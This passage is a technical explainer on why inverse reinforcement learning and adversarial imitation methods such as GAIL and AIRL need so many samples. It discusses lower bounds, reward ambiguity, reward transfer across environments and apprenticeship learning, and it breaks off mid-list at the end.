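GAIL updates its policy with TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. It takes one small policy step per round, whereas Swamy and colleagues' two algorithms make a full reinforcement learning run. GAIL's total number of samples is the number of iterations times the batch size. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* explains that the learner can't ask the expert what to do during training, so it tries actions at random to discover which ones make its behaviour more like the expert's.

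In their own experiments, Swamy and colleagues use 5,000 steps to train the policy in each round, then run four more episodes to train the classifier. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, so the classifier may need up to 4,000 more. Their plots include only the steps used for the policy, so published counts from different papers may not measure the same thing.

### Millions of steps for simple tasks

The appendix of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* lists the iterations and batch sizes, which multiply out as follows:

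| Task | Iterations | Steps per iteration | Total steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole, Mountain Car, Acrobot | 300 | 5,000 | 1.5 million |
| Reacher | 200 | 50,000 | 10 million |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant | 500 | 50,000 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 1,500 | 50,000 | 75 million |

The first three are standard control exercises: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and swinging up a two-link pendulum. Cartpole has four observed numbers and two possible actions. GAIL reached a perfect score there from one recording of about 50 steps, but it trained for 1.5 million steps. So "millions for simple control" roughly describes the budget. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* gives 25 million as GAIL's upper figure, which applies to most of the locomotion tasks, but Humanoid had three times as much.

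The appendix reports scores at the end of training, not when the learner first reached them, so the budget shows only how long training lasted. On Cartpole, two older imitation methods with the same budget also got perfect scores from one recording, so 1.5 million steps may have been far more than necessary.

In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measured how many steps learners took to reach 90% of the expert's score on four MuJoCo tasks. Their standard IRL method needed about 1.7 million steps on one task and still hadn't reached that score on the other three after 1.0, 1.4 and 2.2 million. So the need for more than a million steps isn't just a result of experiments running longer than necessary. The method's reinforcement learning algorithm reuses old data and needs fewer samples than TRPO, however, so these figures don't show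 how much of GAIL's 25 million was necessary.

More practice doesn't always make up for too few demonstrations, either. On Reacher, where a robot arm moves to a target, GAIL with four demonstrations averaged −67 after 10 million steps of practice. That is worse than a random policy, which averages −43, and behavioural cloning, which scored −11 without any practice. With 11 demonstrations, GAIL and behavioural cloning both scored about −6.

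### Does GAIL's count say anything about rewards?

GAIL produces a policy, and its classifier supplies only a temporary reward. When the learner behaves exactly like the expert, no classifier can tell them apart better than chance, so the ideal output is 0.5 for every state and action. A reward computed from that output is the same everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. GAIL's sample counts are therefore only indirect evidence of how many samples it takes to recover a reward.

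Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the classifier so that a usable reward remains. Their method, AIRL, computes the probability that an action came from the expert as

exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the known probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and f is the function to learn. Suppose the expert goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the learner has come to match this. The output must be 0.5 for both actions, so exp f must be 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. That makes f about −0.11 for left and −2.30 for right, and f still ranks the two actions correctly.

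This f is the advantage of each action in the training environment, so it may mislead a learner in a different one. To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward, g(s), which depends only on the state, and a correction, γh(s′) − h(s). They prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected. They also tested transfer on a simulated four-legged robot, disabling and shrinking two of its legs after AIRL had learned the reward. A new policy trained on that reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for the policy GAIL had learned before the legs were changed.

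AIRL's total sample count is unclear because Fu and colleagues don't give the number of policy updates. They used 10,000 steps per update on Ant, Swimmer and HalfCheetah and 2,000 on Pendulum, so 100 updates on any of the first three would take a million steps. They also trained the classifier on the learner's steps from the previous 20 iterations, which gave it more data without requiring more interaction with the environment.

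Their comparison with GAIL is more useful. Both methods used TRPO, 50 demonstrations and the same number of samples. AIRL scored 1,239 on Ant and 1,840 on HalfCheetah, while GAIL scored 1,359 and 1,643. Learning a reward that remains usable after training made little difference to the scores. But this version of AIRL let the reward depend on actions, so the reward was not guaranteed to transfer. With a state-only reward, the HalfCheetah score fell to 892. This may be because there were too few samples or because a state-only reward can't express the task properly.

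*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports one comparison in which replacing GAIL's reinforcement learning algorithm, TRPO, with PPO cut the steps GAIL needed from 25 million to about 10 million. PPO is a related algorithm that uses each batch for several updates. The kind of game and the number of demonstrations stayed the same, so much of the original count must have come from TRPO. The AIRL comparison is weaker evidence, because Fu and colleagues compared final scores rather than the steps needed to reach them.

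*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* adds that GAIL needed about as many environment interactions as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning needs many samples. It also counts against the claim that repeating reinforcement learning is the main problem, since GAIL seems to have needed about as many interactions as one reinforcement learning run.

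### A million leaves

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, the two versions of the game with a full reinforcement learning run in every round need on the order of A^H interactions to get the gap to the expert's performance down to half the best possible value (Theorem 3.1). A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in an episode. The proof slightly generalises a construction from Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis on reinforcement learning.

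The construction is a tree in which the learner starts at the root and each action leads down a different branch. With 2 actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. Only the leftmost leaf gives a reward, which is 1, and the expert reaches it by always going left. A learner has to find that same leaf to get within 0.5 of the expert's reward.

Each episode tests one leaf, so a learner that never repeats a path needs about 524,000 episodes on average, or 10.5 million steps, and 21 million steps in the worst case. With 30 steps per episode instead of 20, there are over a billion leaves and the average rises to 16 billion steps.

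The reward player can't do much to shorten the search. If it puts the reward on the expert's leaf, the learner has to search for that leaf. If it penalises the leaf that the learner reached last, the learner can choose any other leaf, so the round takes few samples, but the learner may go through a million leaves, one per round.

### Why the tree is so hard

The demonstrations already show the solution, which is to go left 20 times. Behavioural cloning would copy this without any interaction. The theorem holds because its algorithms use the demonstrations only to choose rewards, never actions. It applies only to those algorithms, whereas Komanduru and Honorio's lower bound applies to every possible method.

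The tree is also hard only if the transitions are unknown. The IRL program chose the candidate reward itself, so it can look up which leaf has the reward. It lacks only the route to that leaf, which it could compute from the transitions. Trying each action once in each state would reveal them, but there are about 2.1 million state-action pairs, and every episode starts at the root.

Another assumption is that the learner gets no reward before the last step. Suppose instead that each correct step gives a reward of 1 and the learner is given this maximum in advance. It then detects its first mistake immediately, corrects it in the next episode and continues until the next one. It can make at most 20 mistakes, so 21 episodes, or 420 steps, are enough. GAIL's classifier can provide this kind of reward because it scores every state and action.

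Wu and colleagues disagree that this would solve the problem. They argue that even if the reward is high along the expert's path and low everywhere else, a standard algorithm still has to try all the other paths to learn that they are worse. That is true of an algorithm that must find the best policy without knowing the maximum possible reward. But an algorithm that knows the maximum can stop searching once it receives that reward at every step, and one that only has to match the expert can stop once it does.

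Finally, no two paths in the tree meet, so the number of states grows as fast as the number of paths. By contrast, a 20-by-20 grid with 4 actions and 40 steps has about 10²⁴ possible action sequences but only 400 states. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 result that, for problems with S states and a deterministic expert, the number of rounds of interaction grows no faster than H³S²A/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the grid, this is 4 × 10¹⁰/ε, ignoring constant factors. That is still huge, but ten more steps would only about double it, while multiplying the number of action sequences by about a million. The formula is consistent with Theorem 3.1 because the tree has about two million states, which makes S² over four trillion.

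### One search or many?

Ren and colleagues argue that the tree is more than a pathological example. They accept that GAIL and similar methods take only a small policy step in each round, but argue that any such method must still solve a potentially hard exploration problem at least once. This is a weaker claim than saying that the method must solve the problem repeatedly.

Wu and colleagues use a version of the tree in which the learner may have to repeat its search. Each candidate reward gives 1 at the expert's leaf and 1 at one spurious leaf. A learner that tries paths in random order finds one of the two after about 350,000 episodes, or 7 million steps. Half the time it finds the spurious leaf, so the reward player moves the extra reward and the search starts again. On average this takes two searches and 14 million steps, compared with 10.5 million when only the expert's leaf has a reward.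 Adding more spurious leaves makes each search shorter but requires more searches, and the total never exceeds about 21 million steps, twice as many as with no spurious leaves.

The learner may need far more searches if the expert isn't the best policy under the chosen reward. Ren and colleagues point out that nothing prevents this, since the reward player only has to make the expert score higher than the learner. Suppose the spurious leaf has a reward of 2. The learner then goes there every time, and if the reward player keeps moving that reward to a new leaf, there could be a million searches. A more cautious reward player would avoid this by spreading the reward over many leaves. Each leaf would then have almost no reward, so the expert's leaf would be the best again. The number of searches therefore depends heavily on how the reward player chooses rewards.

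Ren and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they tracked the gap between expert and learner over the first 100,000 interactions of a GAIL-like method. As the learner slowly improved under the current reward, the reward kept shifting and widened the gap again. This would waste some samples, but 100,000 interactions are a small part of a run that takes millions, and the measurement doesn't show how many extra interactions the shifting caused.

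### Running robots and mazes

Locomotion looks very different from the tree. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has six motors. Even if each motor had only two settings, there would be 64 actions at each step and about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ paths through a 1,000-step episode. GAIL took 25 million steps, or 25,000 episodes, which is far too few for it to have succeeded by searching through those paths. Yet with four demonstrations it matched the expert, scoring 4,516 against 4,463.

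An experiment in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* shows how much easier the feedback can be. The task was Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, and a constant output of 0.5 replaced the classifier. Every step then earned the same positive reward, so the learner's only incentive was to stay upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score without demonstrations. In the tree, where every episode has the same length, the learner would learn nothing from a constant reward.

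Many small, noisy policy updates are a more likely explanation for GAIL's sample count in locomotion. On HalfCheetah, GAIL made 500 updates and used 50,000 steps to estimate each one. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, so a small batch can be misleading about which actions helped. TRPO limits the size of each update for this reason. Reinforcement learning needs many samples for these updates, but the number doesn't grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

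Mountain Car is more like the tree in that random policies apparently never got out of the valley within the 200-step limit, since they scored exactly −200 in the tests. With three actions to choose from at each step, there are about 10⁹⁵ possible sequences of that length. GAIL still came close to the expert's score within 1.5 million steps. The car's state consists only of its position and speed, and many different sequences lead to nearly the same state, so what the learner discovers on one path helps it on others.

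Maze tasks fit this argument better. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, behavioural cloning reached 74% of the expert's performance. Wu and colleagues' version of standard IRL reached only 21%, even though it mixed expert data into its training. Swamy and colleagues found a similar difference between mazes and locomotion when they let the learner start some episodes in states from the demonstrations. Doing this half the time worked best in locomotion, while doing it every time worked best in the mazes, which Swamy and colleagues put down to the difficulty of exploring a maze.

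## The case that recovering a reward, not just behaviour, is the main cost

In AntMaze, behavioural cloning came closer to the expert than standard IRL did, without any practice in the environment. This result suggests another possible explanation for the sample counts, which is that IRL needs so many samples because it has to recover a reward, not just copy behaviour. While a copied policy only has to be right in the states the learner will meet, a reward has to account for every alternative the expert turned down and should still lead to good behaviour after the environment changes.

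Recovering a reward can't explain GAIL's 25 million steps, since GAIL doesn't keep a reward. The argument applies to methods that do, and some of the extra data they need comes from questions to the expert or demonstrations in additional environments rather than from environment interactions.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Rescaling a reward or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does a less obvious change called potential shaping. Choose any number h(s) for each state and replace the reward r with

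r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of h(s′) over the next states s′) − h(s).

Along any path, the added terms come to

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀),

because everything except h(s₀) cancels. The value of every policy from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and no policy gains on another. The correction term in AIRL has this form, which lets it absorb such changes.

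For example, take the original two-state problem with γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Call the action that leads to state 1 "left" and the one that leads to state 2 "right". With h = 0 in state 1 and h = 10 in state 2, the shaped reward is:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | 0 | 9 |
| State 2 | −9 | 0 |

The learner now receives no reward for being in state 2, but gains 9 for moving there and loses 9 for leaving. Always going right is still the best policy, so no demonstration in this environment can show which of the two rewards the expert has.

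The expert's behaviour reveals less about the reward in states the expert never visits. If no policy can reach a state, the reward there doesn't affect any policy's return. If the expert could enter a state but stays away, the reward there can't be high enough to make a visit worthwhile, but it could be anywhere from just below that level to the lowest value allowed.

### What more demonstrations can't settle

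*How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes IRL as underconstrained even with infinitely many demonstrations. Once the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, further recordings of that policy provide no new information about the reward.

An expert who makes occasional mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. In the maximum-entropy model, the expert takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(ηQ(s, a)). The number η is the inverse temperature, and a higher η means a more consistent expert. It follows that

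Q(s, right) − Q(s, left) = (1/η) · ln(π(right | s)/π(left | s)).

An expert with η = 1 who goes right 90% of the time must value right above left by ln 9, or about 2.2. A learner can work out the scale of the reward from this behaviour only if it knows η, because doubling every reward and halving η produces the same behaviour.

Even this does not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, which lowers both Q values in a state by h(s) and so leaves their difference unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts earlier proofs that shaping is the only ambiguity left when the learner knows the policy of an expert of this kind. A million more recordings would make the estimate of the 90% more precise but provide no information about h.

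Recordings of a consistent expert also can't show what the avoided actions would have done. *Reward Compatibility* proves this with an example in which the expert always takes the same action, which leads from a start state to room A. The other action leads to either room A or room B, and the learner doesn't know which. Suppose a candidate reward is 1 in the start state and in room B, and 0 in room A. If both actions lead to room A, the expert is optimal under this reward. If the other action leads to room B, the expert earns 1 less than it could in every episode. The learner could tell which case holds by trying the other action once, but not from even infinitely many recordings.

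A learner that only copies the expert doesn't need that trial. This is the clearest example of how recovering a reward requires more environment interactions, although here it requires only one.

### Asking about every state

If the ambiguity can't be removed, the learner can at least try to find the whole feasible reward set. *Reward Compatibility* shows that finding this set can require a lot of information from the expert, even in problems with a simple structure.

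The structure is a linear Markov decision process. The learner knows d features of each state and action, and the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features with unknown weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning benefits greatly from this structure, because the number of samples can depend on d instead of the number of states. By Theorem 3.1, learning the feasible set doesn't benefit in the same way. Any method that succeeds on all such problems must, on some of them, query the expert at least as many times as there are states.

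The proof uses one-step episodes, so there are no transitions to learn. There are S states and two actions. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The first action therefore has the same reward θ, between −1 and 1, in every state, and the second always has a reward of 0.

If the expert takes the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If the expert instead takes the second action in just one state, that choice requires θ ≤ 0, while the choices in all the other states still require θ ≥ 0. The feasible set then shrinks from an interval to the single point θ = 0.

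With a million states, a learner that has asked about 999,999 of them and found no exception still can't be certain which set is correct. A learner that accepts a 5% risk of error could check only a random 95% of the states in this example. Either way, the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of states, and with continuous states it is infinite.

These questions go to the expert, not the environment. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the dependence on the number of states disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy. The learner then only has to explore, and the number of episodes depends on the number of features, the horizon and the required accuracy. Theorem 3.1 is therefore a reason to expect methods that aim for the full set to need many demonstrations, but not a reason to expect them to need millions of practice steps.

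The exception in the example also hardly matters in practice. If θ = 1 and every starting state is equally likely, an expert with one exception in a million states loses an average of a millionth of a point per episode. The feasible set still excludes that reward, however small the loss.

### Testing rewards instead of listing them

*Reward Compatibility* proposes a graded measure to replace this all-or-nothing rule. The non-compatibility of a reward r is

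(best total reward achievable under r) − (expert's total reward under r).

The non-compatibility of a reward r is zero exactly when r belongs to the feasible set. Suppose an expert chooses between a muffin, a cake and a soup, and takes the muffin. Two candidate rewards both give 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup, but the first gives 0.99 to the muffin and the second gives it 0. Neither is in the feasible set, because both put the cake first. The first has a non-compatibility of 0.01 and the second has 1, which matches the intuition that the first is nearly right.

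The task changes accordingly. The learner no longer has to produce a set containing infinitely many rewards. It receives a candidate reward and a threshold, and it decides whether the candidate's non-compatibility is below the threshold. The algorithm, CATY-IRL, works in two phases:

1. It explores the environment without any particular reward in mind, so that it can later estimate the best achievable total for whatever reward it receives.
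2. Given a candidate, it averages the candidate's reward over the expert's recordings, subtracts this from the estimated best total and compares the result with the threshold.

The averaging explains most of the saving in expert data, because the learner needs the expert's average score rather than the expert's action in every state. For episodes of ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 877 recordings are enough to estimate that average within 0.5 with 97.5% probability. Testing 100 candidates on the same recordings raises this to 1,798. Neither figure depends on the number of states.

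Theorem 5.1 extends the guarantee to every possible reward at once. In linear problems, the number of recordings needed is then proportional to the number of features, and neither it nor the number of exploration episodes depends on the number of states. Without the linear structure, preparing for any reward can take a number of episodes that grows with the square of the number of states, though testing only a few rewards reduces this.

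However, a low score doesn't make a reward safe to use. Another candidate gives 0.99 to the muffin, 0 to the cake and 1 to the soup. Its non-compatibility is also 0.01, because the expert's choice of the muffin gives no information about the other two. In Lazzati and colleagues' version of the example, the expert's true reward is 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A learner that acts on this candidate picks the soup and scores −1, two points worse than the expert. Much of the reduction in samples from the weaker target comes from not requiring the reward to lead to good behaviour.

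### Copying the behaviour instead

If good behaviour in the same environment is all that matters, the learner can skip the reward and use behavioural cloning, whose main weakness is compounding error. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state that the expert never visited, where the recordings give no guidance, so it makes further mistakes. Suppose it makes a first mistake with probability ε at each step, and that a mistake costs it all the remaining reward, at one point per step. Over H steps, the expected loss is at most

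ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, the learner loses about 5 of 100 points in a 100-step episode. In a 1,000-step episode, it loses about 368, or 75 times as much. If it could recover from every mistake within one step, it would lose only 0.1 points in the short episode and 1 in the long one. The danger of cloning therefore depends on both how often the learner makes mistakes and whether it can recover from them.

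Practice helps because the learner discovers the consequences of its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a world of three rows, in which the learner can move up, move down or stay in its row. It receives a reward in the top two rows, and the expert always stays in the middle one. Suppose the learner has a 10% chance of slipping down at its second step and stays in its row after that. A learner that clones the expert stays in the middle at the first step, and over 100 steps it loses about 10 points on average from slipping. A learner that practises can discover that moving up first is safer, because a slip then takes it only to the middle row and it loses nothing.

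Behavioural cloning doesn't always show this weakness in locomotion tests. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports that it is competitive with GAIL when both have full recordings. The usual comparison keeps only one step in every 20 to make the task harder. GAIL's 200 expert steps come from four recordings of 1,000 steps each, so the expert performed 4,000 steps. In the earlier Reacher result, cloning did far better than GAIL with four demonstrations, so having few recordings doesn't automatically favour the method that practises.

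When the environment is fixed and the recordings are complete, then, millions of practice steps may do little better than none, so the case for recovering a reward must depend on what happens when the environment changes.

### A reward that doesn't transfer

Suppose someone reverses the controls in the two-state problem, so that left now leads to state 2 and right leads to state 1. A cloned policy keeps going right and stays in state 1, where it earns nothing. Starting from state 1 with γ = 0.9, a learner with the true reward goes left and earns a discounted return of 9.

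A learner with the shaped reward from the table does no better than the clone. It has learned that going right in state 1 has a reward of 9. With the controls reversed, it can keep going right in state 1 forever, so it expects a return of 90, but its true return is zero. Potential shaping is harmless only under the transition probabilities used to calculate it, and reversing the controls changed them.

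A demonstration with the controls reversed would expose the error, because the expert would go left. More generally, each environment has its own set of shaping changes that can't be detected from demonstrations in it. If the learner sees an expert with the same reward in two environments, only changes that belong to both sets remain undetectable. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model with a known η, the only changes that are undetectable across both versions of the two-state problem are constant shifts, which don't affect behaviour in any environment.

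Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this isn't enough in practice, because the learner never knows the expert's policy exactly. Their example has two environments. In one, neither action affects the next state. In the other, one action in one state slightly changes the probabilities of the next state. With perfect information, these two environments would also determine the reward up to a constant shift. Yet the exact opposite of the true reward fits both experts almost perfectly, because their actions barely affect where they end up. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a learner with this reversed reward performs very badly.

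It therefore matters how different the two environments are, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure by an angle. With two states, and ignoring constant shifts, the reward changes that are undetectable in each environment form a line in the space of possible rewards. If the two lines are nearly parallel, a reward can be far from the true one but close to both lines. In larger problems the lines become higher-dimensional spaces, and the relevant measure is the second principal angle between them. The first is always zero because both spaces contain the constant shifts.

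Theorem 3.10 turns this into a guarantee. If each expert's policy is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then a learner using that reward in any environment loses at most

C · ε̂ / sin²(θ/2),

where θ is the second principal angle and C depends on the problem. Between the normal and reversed versions of the two-state problem, θ is 84 degrees and dividing by sin²(θ/2) multiplies the error by 2.2. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example, if the one effective action changes the chances by 0.01, θ is about 0.4 degrees and the multiplier is about 98,000.

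C can also be enormous. With the usual entropy model, its factors include the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ) and a term exponential in the effective horizon. For two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, these two factors alone multiply to about 2 × 10¹². The theorem shows that two suitable environments are enough, but it isn't a practical guide to how accurate the demonstrations must be.

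Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's tests are at least consistent with the direction of the theory. They used a grid world in which wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and each provided between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the recovered reward then worked better under a south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged controls. A separate theorem limits the loss from using a single set of demonstrations when the new environment is close enough to the original.

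Finding a transferable reward also brings back the inner loop of repeated reinforcement learning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs on the order of K²/ε̂² rounds for K experts, and each round includes a reinforcement learning run in every expert's environment. For two experts and ε̂ = 0.1, that is 400 rounds and 800 runs, ignoring constant factors. If those runs have to collect samples from the environments, they account for many of the samples needed to find the reward.

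### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Two environments are enough to recover the reward only if they are well chosen. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose environments from a finite list. In each round, the learner picks one, the expert provides m demonstrations in it, and the learner updates its estimate of the reward using all the demonstrations so far.

To choose environments well, the learner needs to know how much each one can reveal about the reward. Villin and colleagues measure this by how sensitive the expert's behaviour there is to a small change in the reward. A few demonstrations will reveal an action's reward if raising it would visibly change the expert's choices, but no number of demonstrations will reveal it if the choices would stay the same. The sensitivity depends on the direction in which the reward changes, and the learner adds up the information it has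 collected along each direction.

An environment's information gain is the largest value, over all directions, of

(information the environment offers) / (information already collected).

Suppose the learner has collected 100 units of information about one aspect of the reward and 1 unit about another. Environment A offers 5 more units about the first aspect, and environment B offers 0.5 about the second. The gains are 5/100 = 0.05 for A and 0.5/1 = 0.5 for B, so the learner chooses B, although A offers ten times as much information. It would choose B 18 times before the two gains became equal.

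This rule also directly targets poor transfer. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in any listed environment is at most proportional to that environment's gain times the remaining uncertainty about the reward. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment with the largest gain.

The gains depend on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, so it has to use its current estimate. Early on, that estimate may be too poor to use, so the theoretical version of the algorithm warms up by going through the environments in turn before it starts choosing among them.

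### The error rate

After n rounds, the largest loss across the listed environments is at most proportional to

d* · d_U / (nm),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the environments can reveal together, and d* is a related measure of how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. This is faster than in the earlier example of estimating a probability, where halving the error took four times as many samples. The reason is that a small error in the reward changes the policy only slightly, and a slightly wrong policy loses value in proportion to the square of the error.

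The number of environments on the list doesn't appear in this rate. Villin and colleagues' guarantee for going through all the environments in turn has that number in place of d_U, so choosing environments has the better guarantee when there are more environments than aspects to learn. For environments that aren't on the list, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments can reveal, and more demonstrations can't reduce it.

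The warm-up severely limits what the theorem covers. The learner needs a minimum amount of information about every aspect before the guarantee applies, and this minimum grows with the fourth power of the horizon. For the settings Villin and colleagues used in their experiments, H = 100 and η = 20, the formula requires at least 7 million demonstrations even with only one aspect to learn, while the experiments used 100. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is conservative, and in practice they set the warm-up to a third of the available demonstrations.

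### Random problems and mazes

In one set of experiments, Villin and colleagues used randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each group of ten environments shared the same reward, and the learner received 100 demonstrations, one per round. They varied how much the environments differed and averaged the results over 20 runs.

When the environments were equivalent, so that a reward learned in one worked perfectly in the others, all the methods, including behavioural cloning, did about equally well. Reward learning had an advantage only when the environments differed. Villin and colleagues then tested the results in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss. The comparison included an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which designs environments by searching for those where the current reward should perform worst. The losses below are multiplied by 100 and cover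 training sets whose environments differed evenly or unevenly.

| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
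| GAIL in one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Active choice helped most when the environments differed unevenly, because some revealed much more than others. In the lower rows, a reward learned in one environment did worse in new environments than a policy copied from one environment. These are worst cases out of 1,000, so the reward may have done better in most of the 1,000. Still, the usual argument for IRL is that rewards transfer and copied policies don't, and in this test that held only for rewards learned from several environments.

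The other experiments used sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 cells and three possible goals. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that going through the mazes in turn reached with 100, which is the fivefold saving. The version with a warm-up caught up only after about 60 demonstrations, so the largest saving came from the version without one, which the theorem doesn't cover.

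The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same. This is useful information about the reward, even though the expert never completes the task. When the learner had to choose all the mazes in advance, it did worse than when it took them in turn.

The error rate probably doesn't explain these savings. Each state-action pair had its own reward parameter, so the random problems had 100 parameters and the mazes had 245. There were therefore probably more aspects to learn than environments. If so, the guarantee for active choice is no better than the one for taking turns.

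### What the demonstration count leaves out

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's inverse temperature. Using the wrong temperature adds an error that more data can't remove. This error grows with the square of the relative mistake, so being 10% off adds a hundredth of what being 100% off could add. The theory doesn't cover a perfectly consistent expert, because the learner infers how much the expert prefers one action to another from its occasional worse choices.

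The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities of every environment on the list. It uses them to calculate how informative each environment is, and Villin and colleagues used them in their experiments to find the best policy for each candidate reward. They count only demonstrations, so their result shows that a learner can find a transferable reward from few demonstrations when it already knows how its environments work.

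Without that knowledge, the practice could require a very large number of interactions with the environment. In the maze experiments, each update of the reward estimate took 100 small steps, and each step required a new policy for every maze chosen so far. With all 100 mazes in use, that is 10,000 policies per update. If learning each policy took just 1,000 interactions, one update would take 10 million. Villin and colleagues note that improving each policy only slightly at each step would avoid these nested training runs.

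Learning the transitions separately would take even fewer samples. The mazes are deterministic, so one simulator query for each of a maze's 245 cell-action pairs would be enough. All 100 mazes would take 24,500 queries, and the learner could reuse the answers for every candidate reward.

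## The case for supplying the transition probabilities instead

A learner with the floor plans of the mazes doesn't need even those 24,500 queries. Several of the best-known early IRL methods assume that someone supplies the transition probabilities.

Supplying the transition probabilities saves about two million trials of each action in the noisy two-state problem. If the learner knows that the chances of reaching state 2 are 0.501 and 0.500, one observed choice is enough to show that r2 ≥ r1. The learner can then compute the best policy for any reward that fits that choice, without running any trials.

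A single choice reveals the order only if the expert never makes mistakes. Suppose the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with an inverse temperature of 1, a true reward of (0, 1) and γ = 0.9. Its two actions differ in value by 0.0009, so it takes the better one 50.02% of the time. The learner would need to watch about 20 million choices to get the order right with 98% probability. The learner no longer needs its own trials, but each demonstration now carries little information because the actions are so nearly tied.

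### Matching the expert's totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use known transitions to match the expert's performance without identifying the expert's reward. They describe each state by k known features between 0 and 1, such as whether a car is in the right lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

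The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same value under every choice of weights. The discounted state visits in the earlier two-state example, (10, 0) for the learner and (1, 9) for the expert, are feature expectations with one feature per state.

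The algorithm builds a list of policies, as Ng and Russell's third algorithm does. It averages the expert's feature totals over the recordings and computes each policy's totals from the transition probabilities. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every listed policy by the largest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. It stops once the margin is at most ε.

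When the loop stops, some random mixture of the listed policies has totals within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that m recordings are enough to come within ε of the expert's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2k/(ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ).

The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, only the number of features.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128-by-128 grid in which 30% of moves went in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, with one feature for each, and set γ to 0.99. According to the formula, coming within a tenth of the highest possible value with 95% probability requires about 100,000 recordings. In the experiment, a few recordings were enough to approach the expert's performance. Learners that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more or never approached it.

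In a second test, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, giving 1,200 recorded steps per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds and found its policies by solving a simplified version of the simulator. In the careful style, the demonstrator spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy 60.4%. The algorithm also imitated a style of hitting as many cars as possible. A person chose each final policy from those the algorithm found, so the test doesn't show how well an automatic choice would have done.

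The guarantee also depends on how the designer scales the features. According to *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012), Abbeel and Ng's method implicitly assumes that the right scale is known. If a designer shrinks one feature a hundredfold, the algorithm tolerates much larger mismatches in that feature, even if it matters a great deal to the expert.

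### Doing better than the expert

Matching totals also means matching the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the designer knows which features are good and which are bad. After flipping the sign of the bad ones, all the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner then plays a game against an opponent who chooses the weights, much like the game between policy and reward that Swamy and colleagues later described:

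1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the weighted reward, and that policy's feature totals.
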